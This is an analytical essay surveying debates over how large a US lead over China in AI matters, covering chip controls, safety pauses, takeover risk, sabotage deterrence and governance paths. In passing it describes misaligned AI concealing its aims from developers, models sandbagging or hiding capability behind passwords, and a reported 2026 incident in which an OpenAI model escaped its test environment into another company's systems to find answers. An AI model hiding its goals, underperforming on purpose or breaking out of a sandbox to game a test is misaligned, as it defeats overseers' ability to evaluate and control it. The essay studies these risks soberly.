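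Sullivan said this no longer suited technologies that so many others depend on. For advanced logic and memory chips, the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". He also said sanctions had forced Russia to put chips from dishwashers into military equipment, and cited this as proof that export controls could weaken an adversary over time. The United States imposed its first round of controls on AI chips for China later that year. The new policy set no size at which the lead would be large enough, and it concerned chips, not AI models.

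Amodei applied the idea to AI in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). His best guess at a strategy was an "entente", in which a coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one". The coalition would secure its supply of chips, keep them from its adversaries, and use AI to become militarily superior. It would also share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, and its adversaries would eventually do better by accepting the same offer than by competing. Amodei hoped the result might be an "eternal 1991", in which democracies kept the upper hand they had at the end of the Cold War. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, called the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to America's security interests.

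In *Machines of Loving Grace*, a temporary lead becomes lasting mainly because the leader uses it to build a coalition. By January 2025, Amodei had added a technical reason. He expected AI smarter than almost all people to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. If China could get that many, both it and the United States would have such AI, and he thought China might pull ahead by devoting more talent and money to military uses. If China could not, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while, and they could use it to build still better AI. He said this might make their temporary lead durable. He added in a footnote that he wanted to prevent authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance, not to deny them the benefits of AI in science and medicine.

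A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he warned of a "runaway advantage" for whoever first used AI to build better AI. He thought China was several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity, and that the critical period for building powerful AI would very likely fall within those years. On this view, the chip lead only has to last through that period.

In another essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei writes that a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. At least four centuries separate those armies, so the comparison, taken literally, implies that military technology would advance about 150 times faster than normal. Aschenbrenner assumed it would advance somewhat more than ten times faster. Amodei probably did not mean the comparison literally, but it is still a claim about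 overwhelming military superiority, which goes well beyond Anthropic's argument about rules and bargaining power.

### Commercial interests

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it proposes. Chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors, a crackdown on distillation would protect its models from cheap imitations, and government support for exports of American AI would bring it customers.

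Reporters at Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, made this argument in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026). They cite an analysis in which Anthropic's models cost two to three times as much as comparable ones from OpenAI and dozens of times as much as DeepSeek's, and suggest that the company should cut its prices instead of hiring geopolitical analysts. They explicitly set aside the merits of Anthropic's proposals, so their article is a reason to check the company's evidence more carefully, but doesn't show that it is wrong. The Decoder noted that Anthropic published its paper during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating export controls.

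Chhabra (2025) testified to the US Senate that Anthropic had stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by entities based in China or other restricted regions. This presumably costs Anthropic sales, but it also makes it harder for Chinese competitors to learn from its models.

### Would the lead matter as much as Anthropic thinks?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, challenged seven of the paper's assumptions in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI. He points out that Amodei's date for transformative AI has moved back from 2026 or 2027 to 2028, and says people in the field have told him since 2017 that AGI was two years away. He also expects AI to spread through economies and armed forces over a decade or more, as electricity and other general-purpose technologies did. If so, a lead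 of one or two years around 2028 would matter much less, and the controls would give China more reason to build a chip industry that the United States could not restrict.

A reader replied that Ding did not take the prospect of very fast AI progress seriously enough. A slip of a year or so in Amodei's forecast is weak evidence against such progress, because in four years AI has gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Ding's argument about adoption is stronger. He cites an OpenAI team of three engineers who built a product entirely with AI-written code and for a time spent every Friday cleaning up that code. A whole army or economy would have far more to reorganise.

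Ding also doubts that China would be better at adopting AI. Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, even though the country has strong cloud companies. This undermines Anthropic's second scenario, in which faster adoption gives China the advantage. If Ding is right, the United States might do well with a lead of only a few months.

*Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, by Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society, challenges the 12-month figure more directly, although he was not replying to Anthropic's paper. Graylin writes that the American lead was once an estimated 12 to 14 months and shrank to two or three while Washington was tightening its chip controls. On those figures, the United States has already had a lead within Anthropic's target range and did not keep it. Anthropic blames the gaps in the controls, whereas Graylin thinks that nobody can contain software and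 know-how for long. A shrinking lead fits both explanations, so a better test would be whether the lead grew again once the government had closed the gaps.

The two also disagree about China's chip industry. Graylin thinks the controls have clearly sped up its development, though it remains one or two generations behind. Anthropic answers this objection by noting in its paper that Beijing began its main chip programmes years before the controls and still cannot make enough advanced chips. Graylin, too, says AI has no finish line, but concludes that the United States should concentrate on putting AI to use and narrow its controls to genuine military and mass-casualty threats.

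He adds that the loudest supporters of the race are AI companies and investors who want lighter regulation and more public money. The point about regulation fits Anthropic poorly, since Amodei has called for mandatory outside testing of advanced models and for giving the government power to block unsafe ones.

### The argument in September 2026

Amodei returned to the subject in September 2026 with an essay calling for slower AI development. Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later endorsed it, according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Amodei still wanted the United States to pull further ahead of China. He expected his proposed measures to widen the US lead significantly over the next three to five years, when he thinks AI will matter most geopolitically.

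In Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), the Chinese technology commentator Xiang Ligang called the essay contradictory because Amodei wanted to restrict China while accepting that a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation. Anthropic held in May that a large American lead would make such cooperation more likely.

In *The Race to What?* (2026), the American critic Stefan Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a slight advantage in the best models would become military domination. Anthropic's figure of 12 to 24 months answers his question about the size of the lead, but doesn't explain how that lead would become military domination.

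Some Chinese researchers also object to the idea that American companies should hold the lead. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes a widely read post by Liu Shengyu, who works at DeepSeek. Liu wants the most advanced AI to be open and cheap for everyone. He does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide that, and especially does not want Anthropic to control such AI.

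## The view that a lead is mainly time to spend on safety

Anthropic expects a lead of one or two years to bring influence over other countries. The leader could also use that time to pause development. If its closest rival is a year behind, it can spend six months checking whether its newest systems are safe to build on and still be ahead when it resumes. Some people value a lead mainly for this reason, and ask how long the leader can slow down without losing the lead rather than whether it can dominate anyone. They fear that AI systems far more capable than people will be misaligned. Alignment research, which tries to prevent this, may need more time than a close race allows.

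### The surgical pause

In 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute asking AI companies to pause for six months. Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism later hosted a debate on the subject among people who all thought AI was dangerous. According to Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023), nobody in the debate would defend the letter's request, although many of them had signed it.

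Most people thought the companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big training runs, so a six-month pause would stop very little. Chips would keep improving during the pause, and the companies would then make one big jump instead of several small ones that researchers could study. If America paused and China didn't, China would also gain six months on America.

The "surgical pause" was an attempt to fix this by choosing the date and length more carefully. Researchers learn more about alignment when they have advanced systems to experiment on, so the leader should wait until just before AI becomes dangerous, then pause for as long as its lead allows. Alexander writes that if the West is about to build dangerous AI and China is two years behind, the right length seems to be 1.9999 years. A company could do this alone, because it would be using its own lead, but it could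 pause for longer if governments or other companies joined in.

The 1.9999 is obviously not meant as a serious figure, but the reasoning behind it has a gap, because the rival's position determines how long the pause can last, regardless of how long the safety work takes. If the work takes three years, the leader must either build the dangerous system with the problem unsolved or let someone else build it first. Alexander called the proposal more a plea to be strategic than a well-thought-out plan. He was willing to consider such a pause if it was short enough that America wouldn't fall behind hostile countries.

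### Aschenbrenner's margin for delay

Aschenbrenner makes a similar argument in *Situational Awareness*, alongside his claims about military power. He thinks the leader may have to slow down at critical moments, for example by delaying six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to be surer that its systems are safe. A healthy lead would make such a delay possible. If the United States led by only two months, he expects it would race through its own intelligence explosion for fear of China's, with no margin for safety. A two-year lead would give it time to deal with problems as they came up.

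A six-month delay would reduce a two-year lead to 18 months, which is still within the range Aschenbrenner considers decisive in a war. He needs such a long lead because he wants the United States to pause and then win. Someone who cared only about the delay could accept a much shorter lead, since six months and a week would be enough to pause for the full six months before a rival caught up.

Aschenbrenner's two arguments are also in tension. If being a few months behind could mean staying behind permanently, every month the leader spends on safety is extremely risky. He uses this reasoning to dismiss a treaty, because he thinks the temptation to race ahead would be too strong for any agreement to hold. A leader deciding on its own whether to stop would face the same temptation. A two-year lead makes it easier to resist, which is probably why he emphasizes the difference between two years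 and two months.

Aschenbrenner also suggests that, instead of stopping completely, the leader could move a large share of its computing power from making systems more capable to making them safe. If progress rose in proportion to computing power, moving half of that power for six months would delay progress by three months, the same as a complete three-month stop.

Cutting the computing power used for research and training may slow progress by a smaller percentage than the cut itself. In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo guesses that the leading companies use about half of their computing power for these purposes. He would like them to use only 20%, a 60% cut, with the rest going to customers. He thinks this might slow progress by 25% to 50%, which over a year would mean losing three to six months of progress.

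### From ten years to almost none

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), sorts possible responses to that risk by how much political will they need and how much time they provide. A company has only as much time as its lead over the next company. A government can presumably find more, since it can make the leader's domestic rivals stop too. Countries acting together don't depend on a lead at all.

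| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many countries, cooperating closely | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside the company | Almost none |
| E | Almost nobody | None |

Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. These percentages are his own judgement, and the difference between them isn't due to time alone. Under Plan A, which allows ten years, powerful people also take the danger seriously, and they would probably make better use of a single month than the people in Plan E would. He concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D, so he thinks even a few months are worth preparing for.

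*AI 2040*, by AI Futures Project, uses the same letters with somewhat different meanings. Its Plan A is an agreement between the United States and China lasting a decade or two. Astral Codex Ten explains that the agreement has a time limit because such agreements tend to break down and a hidden project would eventually catch up. In Plan C, which Kokotajlo nicknames "burn the lead", the US government regulates its companies but won't let China win, so it can slow the companies by a few months at most. In Plan B, it also tries to hold China back, possibly through sabotage.

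*AI 2040* comes with an alignment roadmap that Greenblatt helped to write. AI Futures Project says the roadmap is written for Plan C, which allows much less time than the main scenario. It is a rough draft, closer to research notes than a finished plan. It assumes that a competitor, American or foreign, will overtake a responsible company within one to 12 months. That range is wider than Greenblatt's two to nine months, but it is a planning assumption, not a new measurement of anyone's lead.

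In the roadmap, the company keeps improving its systems until they can take over both AI research and safety research. It then pauses and spends most of its lead making them trustworthy. It should save the rest because it will next hand the management of further development to those systems, which will also need some time to proceed carefully before a competitor catches up. If they need two months, a company with a six-month lead can pause for four.

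The company would adjust the length of the pause as it went along. It would have reason to pause for longer if the systems showed signs of deceiving their developers, and for less time if a rival was closer than expected. With an unusually large lead, it could also take an earlier pause and still have months left for the later one.

According to the roadmap, a company with so little time will sometimes have to go ahead at substantial risk, and a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even if the company follows the plan.

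### A three-month delay

Suppose North is six months ahead of South and stops for three months to work on safety. If South carries on at its usual speed and copies nothing, North is three months ahead when it resumes. A second three-month pause would leave the two level.

But South might speed up. If its own AI systems start doubling its research speed just as North stops, South does six months' worth of work in three months and catches up.

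South could also slow down. Kokotajlo thinks much of China's progress comes from copying American companies, so the most effective way to slow China might be to slow the United States. If South's speed halved once North stopped producing anything new to copy, South would do only six weeks' work during the delay, and North would still be four and a half months ahead.

Kokotajlo's point seems right for a slowdown lasting years but less convincing for a three-month delay. South is six months behind, so it still has six months of North's earlier work to copy and might not slow down at all. South would slow down sooner if it mostly copied North's newest products as soon as they came out.

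Theft is much worse for North. If South steals the weights of North's best system on the first day of the delay, North loses its six-month lead before the safety work has begun, and South moves ahead during the rest of the delay.

| What South does during the delay | Position when North resumes |
|---|---|
| Continues at its usual speed | North is 3 months ahead |
| Slows to half speed because it has less to copy | North is 4.5 months ahead |
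| Doubles its speed | Level |
| Steals the weights, then works as fast as North | South is 3 months ahead |
| Steals the weights, then works half as fast as North | South is 1.5 months ahead |

In the last case, North resumes work at twice South's speed and catches up after another three months. If South could work only a fifth as fast, perhaps because it had far fewer chips, North would catch up in about three weeks. A large advantage in computing power therefore gives the leader some protection even after a theft, but South would have been ahead for part of the most dangerous period.

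The roadmap includes a related case, in which China's progress depends mostly on leaked American models. An American company could then slow down early while giving up almost nothing, by going only as fast as China would have gone without the leaks. This helps only before the leader has built the dangerous system, because once that system has been stolen, slowing down no longer keeps the rival from having it.

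### Whether a few months would be enough

Kokotajlo doubts that any of this gives enough time. In 80,000 Hours, he says that three months is nowhere near enough to solve alignment, even with expert AI help, and that it will probably take more than a year. A capable misaligned system might realise that its aims differ from its developers' and hide this until it no longer needed to, so the developers couldn't simply test for the problem and fix it. They might also have to stop and restart training several times with a different design. Three such stops of three months each would take nine months, the top of Greenblatt's range for Plan C.

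Making a system safe may also require extra resources on an ongoing basis. Kokotajlo compares a safe system to a car, which costs more with seat belts and airbags. If a safe system takes longer to train than an unsafe one, the leader loses time throughout the transition, not only during the pause.

He isn't sure that a decade would be enough if people did all the research themselves. But he finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers, as capable as people and thinking 100 times faster, could finish within a few years. Developers would first have to make those researchers trustworthy, and Plan C allows only a few months for that.

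Kokotajlo's view is mostly intuition, and part of his argument is that most things take more than three months. He acknowledges that views vary. Someone who expects alignment to be fairly easy might think six months would remove most of the danger, while Kokotajlo thinks it would remove rather little. The two could agree on the size of the lead and still disagree about whether it was worth having. Kokotajlo proposes getting the time from an agreement, while Aschenbrenner proposes building a longer lead.

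### Racing can use up the time

A leader that speeds up to lengthen its lead also brings dangerous AI closer. Suppose North would reach dangerous AI in 36 months with a three-month lead, or in 24 months with a nine-month lead if it raced. Racing would give North six more months to spend on safety at the end, but everyone would have 12 fewer months before then. Racing makes sense only if a month at the end is worth more than two earlier months.

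Later months might well be worth more for safety research, because researchers would have more advanced systems to study and those systems could do some of the work. The roadmap includes a guess that AI will make safety research about three times faster, on average, in the stage leading up to superhuman programming ability. At that rate, the six extra months would be worth 18 ordinary ones, more than the 12 that North gave up.

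But the threefold speedup applies only to research, not to legislation, diplomacy or the public's adjustment to AI. AI systems also tend to be worse at work that people find hard to check, which includes much of the thinking behind alignment. The earlier months have some value too. In 2023, the few alignment researchers Alexander had asked said they still had plenty of work to do on GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

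A leader can lengthen its lead without bringing dangerous AI any closer, for example by stopping a rival from stealing its weights. Aschenbrenner wants American companies to tighten their security before anything else, and this is the more persuasive part of his case. Racing without good security could be the worst choice, because the rival copies the extra progress and the lead disappears, but the dangerous systems still arrive a year early.

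### Would a leader really spend its lead?

According to *Pause For Thought*, OpenAI and an earlier version of DeepMind had promised to spend their lead on safety when the time was right, "with varying levels of believability". The roadmap is a recommendation, and it includes a warning that companies will probably behave much less reasonably. It also raises the option of a company letting itself be overtaken and giving its safety research to whoever leads next, but predicts that chief executives will strongly resist this. In *AI 2027*, a close committee vote decides whether the leading company slows down.

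A government might find it hard to sustain a pause. In the 2023 debate, Nora Belrose argued that politicians would come under pressure to lift it quickly as countries that hadn't paused caught up, and that a sudden restart would be more dangerous than a gradual one.

Matthew Barnett had the opposite worry in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), that a pause might not end. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which later became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants. An AI leader whose three-month pause became permanent would lose its lead completely. But Germany had no rival that could overtake it for good while its reactors were idle. An AI leader in a close race would, so a pause that ends too early seems the more likely failure.

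Leaders may become more willing to spend a lead on safety after a serious incident. In 2026, an OpenAI model taking a hacking test broke out of its test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to look for the answers. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026), a post, describes how researchers' optimism faded after the hack and calls a pause or slowdown "pretty likely". Its author, who had supported a pause, nevertheless became more wary of one.

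Kokotajlo has also come to think that the United States should regulate AI at home first and then see what China does, partly because many Americans already want strict rules whatever other countries do. If he is right about public opinion, voters might push a government to use up part of its lead even if it wasn't sure China would follow.

### Knowing how much there is to spend

A leader also has to know how large its lead is. Suppose North's best guess is six months, but the true figure could be anywhere from three to nine. After a three-month delay, it could be six months ahead or level. To be sure of staying ahead, it has to keep the delay shorter than three months, the lowest plausible estimate of its lead. A leader that can't rule out theft has to put that estimate close to zero.

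The starting date is uncertain too. North could stop too early and spend the pause studying systems that are less useful for safety research, or stop too late, after building the system it was worried about. Supporters of the surgical pause recommended being very conservative about both the date and the length, but a short pause that starts early loses much of the benefit of choosing the moment carefully.

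North could review its pause for safety work every few weeks, watch what South releases, and resume if South came too close, so it doesn't have to fix the length in advance. But South's public products would show only the minimum it could do, since it might have better unreleased systems. Good intelligence about South would therefore give North more usable time even if the real lead stayed the same. If North could raise its lowest plausible estimate of the lead from three months to five, it could safely pause for almost two more months.

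## The view that no lead within reach is worth racing for

If a country can't measure its lead, it can't be sure that racing will make the lead long enough to matter. Several critics of racing see other problems too. Some doubt that a race would give anyone a decisive lead. Others accept that it might, but expect rivals to attack before the leader could use it, or the leader to lose control of its own systems. Most would prefer an agreement to limit AI development, but supporters of racing answer that no such agreement would last.

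### One step ahead is not enough

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, define racing as acting mainly to get AGI before anyone else. A country that races avoids rules that would slow its own companies and tries to slow its rivals. They argue that racing is against a country's own interests, partly because the benefits of getting AGI first may be smaller than they look.

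Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum picture AI progress as a series of capability levels. People who favour racing seem to assume that at some level, an AI system gives its owner a decisive advantage over anyone on the level below. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find it more plausible that a country with a level-30 system could dominate one at level 15, but not one only slightly behind. The level numbers are illustrative.

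The argument has three premises. First, the rival will defend itself with its own AI, so a decisive lead depends on the gap between the two countries' systems at the same moment. Second, progress comes in small steps, so no single step opens a decisive gap. Third, a race is unlikely to open a gap of many steps, because the follower can steal or sabotage the leader's work. If all three are true, a country could have AI that would have conquered the world of five years earlier and still be unable to conquer a rival two months behind.

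The second premise matters most, and it depends on the speed of progress. If North and South both climb one level every two months, a six-month lead puts North three levels ahead. For the same lead to put North 15 levels ahead, both would have to climb five times as fast. So the argument works well if progress stays steady, but less well if there is a rapid intelligence explosion of the kind Aschenbrenner has in mind.

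Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that a decisive advantage requires someone to control the leading systems, and that an intelligence explosion makes it more likely that no one will. Their argument allows for a large gap but gives the leader a reason to fear one.

Their argument about the third premise is mainly about the risk of theft. On a common five-level scale of computer security, they put AI companies in 2025 at level two or three. A company needs level five to keep out a determined, well-resourced state, and they doubt that any company could get there with a few months of quick fixes. They also admit that AI might help defenders more than attackers. They say none of these considerations is conclusive, and they lower their estimate of the benefits of racing only modestly.

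Mateusz gives an extreme example of a technological gap that has not been decisive. Between a few dozen and a few hundred people live on North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal with stone-age technology, and they have violently resisted every attempt at contact. A modern army could obviously take the island, and Mateusz concedes that industrial countries have little to gain there. He argues that moral objections limit what even a much more powerful country can impose on a rival.

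If a race produced no decisive lead, he adds, the two sides might end up in a standoff like the Cold War, but with AI-enhanced armed forces, and a proxy war could grow into a conflict more destructive than any in history. A paper from RAND suggests that countries that lose the sprint to advanced AI could pull ahead later if they were even modestly better at managing its risks and recovering from accidents.

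### If superintelligence really were decisive

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. Most people who favour racing have to believe both assumptions, since otherwise there would be no need to hurry. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous for the country that does it.

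The first danger is war. If an American superintelligence would leave China at America's mercy, China has a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds. An all-out nuclear attack would be suicidal, but China might think it could attack data centres and chip factories with hackers or conventional missiles and keep the conflict limited. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to transformative AI in which the countries that were behind regularly turned to direct military conflict.

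They see three ways to avoid this, none of them much use to a country that wants to race:

- China might not realise how important superintelligence is. But then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either.
- The United States might hide how close it was. But China could watch its construction sites, energy use, supply chains and researchers.
- China might think it had a good chance of winning. But then the race would be very close, and the United States would have no spare time for safety.

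Secrecy doesn't solve the problem. If Chinese spies can get into the American project, China can keep up by stealing its work. If they can't, China has more reason to attack.

This part of the argument is convincing about China's motive but less so about what China would do. China would be attacking a nuclear power over a forecast about a machine that didn't exist yet, and would have to trust the United States to respond with restraint. Katzke and Futerman also need the jump in capability to be sudden, because they think a slow one would let other countries keep pace. But a sudden jump might not give China enough warning to attack, so their case for war depends heavily on China seeing the preparations.

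The second danger is losing control of the system. A superintelligence able to defeat a great power's armed forces could presumably defeat those of the country that built it. To be decisive, it would also have to beat every other advanced AI system, which suggests that it had improved very quickly. Methods for controlling earlier systems might then stop working before anyone had developed better ones. Racing makes this worse because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, if a race doubles the speed of AI development, researchers have half as long to work with the systems at each level of capability.

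The point about severity is hard to dispute, but the one about likelihood is weaker. Fast progress makes control harder, but Katzke and Futerman say they take no position on how hard it is to begin with. Their argument therefore supports only the claim that fast progress raises the probability of losing control, yet they conclude that the probability would be high. Someone who expects alignment to be easy could accept every step of the argument and still think the risk worth taking.

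The third danger is that the lead would make a coup in the United States much easier. Whoever controlled the American system, perhaps one company or one part of the security services, would have the same advantage over other Americans that the United States had over China. Katzke and Futerman think an AI system would have to put constitutional principles above its operators' orders, much as soldiers should refuse illegal ones. They doubt that a hurried, secret project would achieve this. Their inference seems sound for a project under one person's control, but less so if several institutions had to approve anything the system did.

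These arguments don't apply to every kind of lead. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from the more common American policy of keeping a general technological advantage over China, which need not include such a race. Their paper is a good answer to Aschenbrenner, who expects complete military dominance, but a weaker one to Anthropic's 2026 paper, which advocates a lead for the sake of rules and bargaining power. Still, Anthropic can't guarantee that Beijing will believe it wants only that, especially when its chief executive has written about "robust military superiority".

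A critic of racing can make both this argument and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's. The leader has taken large risks for a modest gain unless its lead is decisive, in which case its rivals have strong reason to stop it.

### Rivals would not wait

The best-known version of that last idea is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which argues that great powers would sabotage any project that looked likely to give one of them control over the rest. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang is an AI entrepreneur.

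They expect rivals to use force, if necessary, to prevent a "strategic monopoly", their term for a decisive military advantage. They distinguish this from "subnuclear dominance", in which a country could subdue its adversaries in most conflicts, for example with a cyberweapon that destroyed their infrastructure, but couldn't stop them from retaliating with nuclear weapons.

Sabotage could begin with hackers quietly spoiling a training run and end with missiles hitting a data centre. In a later defence of the idea, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that it would work because the most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings that are too large and hot to put underground easily. They add that security at most AI companies is poor, and that a powerful state could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

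On this view, being far behind in AI doesn't stop a country from interfering with its rival. Suppose a country called South is three years behind a rival called North. South could still corrupt North's data or bomb its power supply, but it needs time to act. If North takes 12 months to get from automated AI research to superintelligence, and South takes three months to notice and two to prepare an attack, South can stop North with seven months to spare. If North takes only four months, South is too late.

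Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say this kind of deterrence already exists, but could easily go wrong. They want governments to tell each other which actions would provoke which responses, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see more of what happens inside the centres. They would let countries keep competing, and recommend that the United States make advanced chips at home and put AI into its economy and armed forces, as long as it doesn't try for a monopoly.

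History gives the theory some support. *Superintelligence Strategy* recalls that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and in both cases the stronger country would have been attacking the weaker one. The United States was also the stronger side in its campaign against Iran's nuclear programme, which Hendrycks and Khoja offer as a parallel. A country losing an AI race would have to attack a stronger opponent, which is much riskier.

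### Objections to deterrence by sabotage

Much of the criticism concerns timing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risk of extinction from AI, published David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* in 2025. The paper examines whether the plan meets the usual conditions for deterrence. The plan assumes that rivals can detect and interrupt some stage of AI progress in time. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest drawing the line at fully automated AI research. Abecassis objects that such research might lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this would take months to years according to most forecasts, and that governments could draw the line earlier if they had better information about each other's projects.

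Several critics also say the line is too vague. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can work. American generals have said they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But a blackout is obvious to everyone, while AI systems take over research gradually, inside a company's own buildings, so outsiders could honestly disagree about whether the company had crossed the line.

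In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney attack the comparison with nuclear weapons. By Hendrycks and Khoja's account, the essay argues that countries couldn't count on retaliation and might not know who had attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that their plan needs neither, because sabotage is meant to stop a project before it succeeds, not to punish a country afterwards, and it works even if nobody knows who did it. This seems right. Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that anyone would gain a decisive lead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja respond with the familiar argument about an intelligence explosion.

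Three RAND researchers, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), raise the most serious objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They point out that a country loses its project whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is attacked. If the two outcomes are about equally bad, the country might as well carry on and hope the attack fails.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would be useful even if it didn't stop the project. The country would have to spend money on defences, which would slow it down, and it might choose less alarming methods. If it put its data centres in bunkers and refused to talk, others would know what it intended and could consider stronger measures. This is a reasonable defence of deterrence as a way to slow a project. But it doesn't support the original claim, that no power would dare to try for a monopoly, unless the country stood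 to lose much more than its AI project from those "stronger measures", which in practice means a threat of war.

Rehman and colleagues also worry that a country acting on poor intelligence might attack a harmless project. Hendrycks and Khoja say this danger exists in any race to superintelligence, with or without their plan. They're partly right, and better communication would help. But a government that has spent years preparing to sabotage its rival's data centres will have an attack ready when it gets a false alarm.

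Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are open to deterrence but doubt that it could last. As companies improve their security, quiet sabotage gets harder, and eventually only missiles may work. Better algorithms and chips could also make very large data centres unnecessary, leaving rivals with nothing obvious to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that deterrence would hold for some years, until countries could agree on inspections.

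Other researchers at RAND want to reduce the fear that makes sabotage attractive. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and greater resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) also calls for making American AI more resilient, so that the country's technological progress isn't disrupted. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend almost the opposite, because they want AI projects to stay visible and vulnerable. Resilience would give a country less reason to attack, because it would expect to survive its rival's breakthrough, but it would also make racing easier by protecting the country's own project from attack.

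### Four paths, and an unmeasured lead

In May 2025 two other MIRI researchers compared sabotage with the main alternatives in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), which describes four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. Under a "Halt", countries jointly stop developing the most dangerous systems, possibly for decades. In a "US National Project", the American government races to superintelligence and uses it to control AI development everywhere. Under "Light-Touch", governments leave companies mostly alone, as they did at the time. "Threat of Sabotage" resembles MAIM.

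| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government or values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements, and they assume that countries carry out the Halt. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that doing so would be difficult and that the Halt lacked political support.

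They list seven ways the National Project could fail, roughly in the order a government would meet them. The first is that the American lead turns out to be too small. Later ones include war, misaligned AI, and a superintelligence that works but can't overcome nuclear deterrence. They don't say how many months of lead would be enough. They mark "How do you measure the US lead?" as especially important among roughly 400 research questions.

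Tests of Chinese models would answer only part of the question. A developer can make a model perform badly on purpose, or train it to show its full ability only when someone enters a password. Even with an honest developer, a test can show that a model is able to do something but can't reliably show the most it could do. The US government would also need to know how many chips China makes and smuggles in, how good its researchers are, whether it has a secret project, and how likely it is to steal American model weights. Barnett and Scher also leave open how much extra lead the United States would gain by combining its companies' computing power, although that gain is one of the main reasons for a national project.

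They reject the race largely regardless of these uncertainties, because they expect a superintelligence built in a hurry to be misaligned and to cause human extinction. It would therefore be about equally bad whether the United States or China built it first. If the chance of extinction were 90%, the winner would matter in only one case out of ten. On this view, a longer lead is valuable only if the leader uses it to stop. Aschenbrenner thinks researchers can probably solve alignment during the transition, so he believes it matters enormously who wins. A more accurate estimate of the lead would not settle this disagreement.

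Barnett and Scher still want to keep chips, model weights and research secrets from spreading, as most supporters of racing do. The fewer countries that can build dangerous AI, the easier it is to get all of them to stop. They also suggest that a government determined to gain a decisive advantage should work out which capability it needs, since it might then be able to stop well short of superintelligence.

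### Would an agreement break down?

Supporters of racing have a good answer to most of these critics, which is that the alternative wouldn't work. Aschenbrenner dismisses a treaty because each side would be tempted to rush ahead, and each would also fear that the other was about to. In a passage quoted by Amadori and colleagues, he says the United States should instead offer China a deal once it's clear that America will win. China would accept limits on AI in return for a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs.

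Aschenbrenner's timing does solve one problem, because a country that has fallen far behind can't easily break out of an agreement and win. But the United States first has to get that far ahead, and he himself mentions the danger that China might make a last-ditch military attempt at sabotage. China would also have to believe American promises when the United States no longer needed to keep them.

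Katzke and Futerman mainly reply that he has misjudged the temptation to break the agreement. If racing is likely to end in war or loss of control, a sensible government wouldn't want to break the agreement unless it thought the other side was already doing so. Imperfect inspections would be enough if they kept that suspicion low.

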